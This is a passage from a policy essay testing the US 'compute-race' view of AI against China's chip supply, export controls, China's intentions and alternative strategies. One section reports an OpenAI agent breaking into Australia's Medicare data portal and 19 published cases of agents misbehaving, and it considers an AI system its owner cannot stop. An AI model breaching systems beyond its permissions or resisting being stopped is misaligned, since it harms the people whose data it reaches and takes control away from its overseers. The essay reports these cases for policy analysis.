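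These findings strengthen the belief that very powerful AI may come soon, but it is less clear what they imply about the importance of chips. If AI systems are finding better methods, ideas may matter more than the size of a data centre. Supporters of the compute-race paradigm can answer that AI systems that do research also need chips, so a company with more chips can run more of them. Anthropic has both good ideas and many chips, so its progress cannot show which matters more.

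China's position looks at first like an anomaly, because its models are closer to America's than its supply of chips would suggest. A rough formula gives the lag to expect:

L = log R / log g

Here L is the lag in years, R is how many times more compute the leader has, and g is how many times a leading developer's effective compute grows each year. If R is 7 and g is 4, which is the growth rate in McGuire's argument for the controls, the lag should be about 17 months. Wang estimates only six to nine months.

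But training methods also improve. If they cut training costs fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, and Chinese developers learn them as soon as American ones do, effective compute grows 16-fold a year for both, and the expected lag falls to about eight months. That fits what Wang describes, but the match may be luck, because both growth rates are guesses and a country's total stock of chips is a poor guide to any single training run. Still, the calculation shows that compute can matter a great deal even if the lag is only a few months.

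Supporters of the paradigm can point to other explanations for the small American lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, listed smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation from American models. In November 2026 Washington and the American laboratories acted against all three, and Parekh thought the lead was growing to nine months, from between three and six.

If those measures work, the next two years will be a better test than the last two. The lag should grow as China's chip shortage gets worse. If Chinese developers stay just as close without American chips or American outputs, the paradigm's supporters will have few explanations left. It would be worse for them if a developer with a fraction of the compute took the lead and held it through several generations of models. One surprise on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 would not be enough, since both sides fit R1 into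 what they already believed.

### If the controls fail or help Chinese chipmakers

China's government does not publish a count of its AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They bought satellite images of the site and counted the cooling units. From each unit's size and type, they worked out how much heat it could remove, and so how much power the buildings' computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three of them were already running.

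They then used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips the buildings held. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, which together do the work of about 81,000 H100s, though the true equivalent could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and the top of the range is about 12 percent. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

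*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Much of the gap comes from a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

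This is the best evidence so far that the controls restrict China, and it counters the criticism that they had simply failed, though not the criticism that they would build up Chinese chipmakers in the long run. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a finished model is easier than training one, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as starting to power training too. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

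Chinese companies have given conflicting accounts of how well they are doing. In 2025 a Huawei executive said domestic firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. A few months later, Chinese technology leaders were playing down the chances of catching up, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Both statements could be self-interested, since Huawei wants to sell the chips it makes and AI developers want access to chips.

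Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei could not make enough chips even for its home market. This supports both sides, because China is clearly short of chips, which was the aim of American export controls, but Huawei can also sell everything it makes. It does so even though Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. The controls and Beijing's discouragement of Nvidia have given Huawei customers it might not have won on quality.

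The events of November 2026 show how supporters of the compute-race paradigm respond when chips leak to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The board reinstated him 11 days later, with Trump's encouragement. Pensalwar and colleagues estimated that $10 billion worth of restricted chips had reached China.

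Within days of the resignation, the administration tightened the rules. Foreign data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also lists new licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which suggests the Commerce Department had lost some of its authority over chips. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

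Tightening enforcement is a sensible response to chip smuggling, but if officials always blame enforcement, no amount of smuggling can count as evidence against export controls. Trump's H200 sales make the policy even harder to judge, because supporters of strict controls can blame the sales if Chinese AI improves. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

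Defenders of the compute-race paradigm would find it much harder to explain away large Chinese data centres full of competitive Chinese chips. Jake Sullivan himself accepted this in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted by the website Kritik Bakis. He and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, wrote that in one of their scenarios chip controls would become "essentially useless" if China developed a viable alternative. Epoch AI's forecasts for 2028 provide a date for checking China's progress. People would still dispute whether the controls had sped up the Chinese chip industry, because nobody can observe how it would have grown without them.

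However, the compute-race paradigm might survive the failure of export controls. British governments gave up strict money-supply targets in the 1980s but still put inflation first. Washington could similarly lose export controls as a tool and look for another way to win the race.

### If China is not racing to AGI

The race view also depends on what China's leaders want. Their published plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. It calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and it sets no target for AGI. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–30 Five-Year Plan also called for AI throughout the economy, and for "extraordinary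 measures" to achieve breakthroughs in several technologies, including chips.

Other evidence suggests that China is pursuing frontier AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, told officials to take the development of AGI seriously. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his company's aim, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company wanted to go beyond it to superintelligence. American companies say similar things without speaking for their government. China's companies may be racing to build AGI while its government is mostly interested in using AI in factories and hospitals.

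Beijing's decisions about chips are better evidence of what it expects from AI than its slogans are. A government that expected decisive AI within two or three years would want every good chip it could get, yet in 2025 China discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20. Supporters of the race view can reply that Beijing is preparing for a longer contest and will accept a slower start to become independent of foreign chips. That is plausible, but a longer contest weakens the case for export controls that work best in the short run.

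The small size of Chinese data centres is also weak evidence that China is not trying to build the most powerful models, because export controls limit how many chips it can buy. A satellite image may not show whether a country cannot buy enough chips or does not want them.

Sullivan and Feldman treat China's intentions as an open question, which is a large concession from an architect of the controls. They add that if the United States reached superintelligence first, China would probably "flip into racing mode overnight". A cautious government should allow for that possibility. But the argument replaces the claim that China is racing with the claim that it could start, which justifies much less haste. The argument also makes present evidence about China's aims almost irrelevant.

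Supporters of the compute-race paradigm would struggle to explain why China, if it had plenty of its own chips, still built nothing on the scale of the largest American projects. Inspections could provide even stronger evidence. If Beijing let foreigners inspect its biggest data centres and they found no frontier training, it would be hard to keep believing in a secret race.

### If the lead brings no lasting advantage

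American companies have had the best language models since before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but Chinese developers have usually produced something comparable within a year. America's lead in hardware has not secured a lead in the use of its models either. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, pointed out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread. This is a problem for the market-share view too, because a customer can run a Chinese model on American chips.

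Supporters of the compute race answer that the decisive advantage comes later, when AI can do most AI research. A lead of a few months would then be worth more because AI would progress further each month. For example, METR estimated in early 2025 that time horizons, the length of tasks AI can handle, had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a developer six to nine months ahead can handle tasks about twice as long as its rival can. When horizons double every 3.6 months, the same lead lets it handle tasks three to six times as long.

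This is a good argument for taking leads more seriously as progress accelerates, but it does not show that the gap in months will grow. If the follower also uses AI to speed up its research, it may stay the same number of months behind. The leader pulls away only if the follower cannot copy its methods or lacks the chips to use them.

RAND's point about total compute is another defence of the compute-race paradigm. A country with an equally good model but fewer chips can run fewer copies of it, so its factories and armed forces will get less from it. How much the country with more chips gains depends on how quickly its organisations can use the extra copies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect people and organisations to be the main limit, in which case idle chips would be worth little.

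The compute-race paradigm would be hard to defend if an American company automated its research, a Chinese company did the same six months later, and neither country was clearly stronger after several years. But the United States would find this out only after running the whole race. Until then, the best evidence on whether a short lead matters may come from hacking. Claude Mythos and similar models gave American defenders a head start in finding flaws in software. That lead will have brought a lasting benefit if their networks are much safer by the time Chinese models can find the same flaws, but will have achieved very little if the networks are just as exposed.

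### If the leader cannot control its own systems

The compute-race paradigm assumes that whoever builds powerful AI can use it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune.

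The victim was a close American ally, and no Chinese company was involved. The race view gave officials no reason to expect that. They had worried about China stealing American models or building its own, and had designed the controls on chips and model weights for those dangers.

So far the harm has been small enough to treat as an engineering problem. Supporters can say that OpenAI found faults in its agents, disclosed them and can fix them, and that less careful developers would do worse, so it is better for America to stay ahead. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that such reasoning can survive serious accidents. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. Accidents like this led to better safety devices, but the American stockpile kept growing for several more years.

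A serious accident caused by haste might help those who want a bigger lead, because they could argue that the developer had been under too much pressure. They would find it much harder to explain a disaster at a company that was well ahead and had taken its time. If such a company could not stop its own system, a bigger lead would look useless or even dangerous.

Of the five, an AI system that its owner could not stop seems the most likely to change how officials rank their goals. It would make winning the race look less desirable, whereas failed chip controls would discredit only a tool. Voters could see the effects for themselves, as they saw rising prices in the 1970s, so nobody would need an agreed measure of capability to recognise the failure. People could still dispute the cause, and security officials would probably look first for a hacker or a careless employee.

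### Four possible successors

Monetarism was ready when Keynesian policy failed, and macroprudential regulation was ready when the 2008 financial crisis hit. A crisis in AI policy would most help whichever group already had a worked-out alternative. Kapoor and colleagues propose resilience, and Sullivan and Feldman propose planning for several futures at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes deterrence. Others want negotiated limits on frontier AI.

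| Approach | Highest goal | Main tools | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | A society that can withstand AI's harms and use its benefits | Better defences, institutional reform, measurement of AI's effects | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, with a new research organisation |
| Deterrence | No country gains sole control of superintelligence | Threats of sabotage, security for chips and model weights, domestic chipmaking | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang |
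| Negotiated limits | People keep control of AI | Caps on training, registers of chips, inspections | Lifland, Tegmark and, in part, Beall |
| Several futures | American advantage, whichever way AI develops | Scenario tests, reversible policies, tracking of evidence | Sullivan and Feldman |

Resilience grew out of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They and Bommasani now call AI transformative and expect capable models to be widely available whatever governments do. It therefore makes sense to prepare for misuse as well as to align or restrict models. A hospital with secure computers is safer whether the attacker uses an American model or a Chinese one, so this preparation is useful even if nobody can tell which country is winning the race.

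It is easier to add resilience to the compute race than to replace the race with it. The June 2026 order set up a clearinghouse for fixing software flaws while keeping American dominance as its stated purpose. Resilience also takes time to build, and self-improving AI might not leave much. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that self-improving AI is as close as many forecasters think, because most tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, so this part of their case is testable, unlike most positions in this debate.

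Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the opposite assumption, that superintelligence could let one country dominate the rest. They argue that rivals would act to prevent this. A government that saw another getting close could disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think governments should make the threat explicit. If they are right, a government that tries to win the race outright risks being attacked.

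Accepting this plan would be a third-order change, because America would give up sole possession of superintelligence as a goal. Schmidt supports it even though he did so much to promote the race. But the plan still includes chip security and economic competition with China, so much of the existing policy would survive. The lack of a reliable measure of progress is also a serious problem for the plan, because each side has to know how close the other is to superintelligence, and AI research can speed up inside an ordinary data centre without any visible sign. A government that guessed wrong might attack unnecessarily or wait too long.

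A treaty would need good information as well, though its members could agree to provide it. Horinger shows that outsiders can locate a large data centre and estimate its capacity to within a factor of about two, but cannot see what its chips are computing. That might be enough to notice a huge secret project, but enforcing a cap on training would require inspectors or monitoring equipment on site. The US and China could discuss such checks in their new dialogue, but neither has offered to accept them.

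Negotiated limits would change national priorities more than any other proposal, because both countries would have to put control of AI above winning the race. Sullivan and Feldman call mutual restraint "plausible" in their most dangerous scenario, but expect it to be fragile, since each side could gain a great deal by cheating. The idea has many supporters among researchers but few in the governments that would have to sign.

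Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible worlds, based on three yes-or-no questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether breakthroughs will be hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. They do not pick one of these worlds.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main task for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first, with the strictest enforceable controls, and explore mutual restraint |
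| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Manage a large lead and pace development for safety |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Prepare the country for AI threats and keep the technology from rogue states |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences or to block others |
| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | Fund steady research, spread AI quickly and keep chip controls |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and shared prosperity |
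| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad, with less help from chip controls |
| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, as with 5G mobile networks |

The table helps show what people disagree about. The compute-race paradigm is a plan for the first world, the market-share view makes most sense in the seventh and eighth, and resilience is the main task in the third. Evidence from late 2026 makes superintelligence look more likely than it did when the essay appeared, but a Chinese lag of months could fit either answer to the second question, and the third question is unresolved. The first and third worlds therefore both look possible, and chip controls would be far more useful in the first.

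Officials would choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how much damage the policy would do if they were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the world was changing. If the White House had done this in 2022, it would have had to write down what evidence would make it relax the controls, which would have partly supplied the missing score.

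By Hall's definition this is still not a new paradigm, because Sullivan and Feldman want to extend American advantages over China in all eight worlds and call compute the foundation of AI capability. They offer a way to change tools before a crisis forces the change. It would be hard to keep changing tools as estimates of the most likely world change, because companies plan around export rules for years and governments set up offices to enforce them. Someone would also have to decide which world is most likely, and the people with the authority to do that in 2026 had mostly made up their minds.
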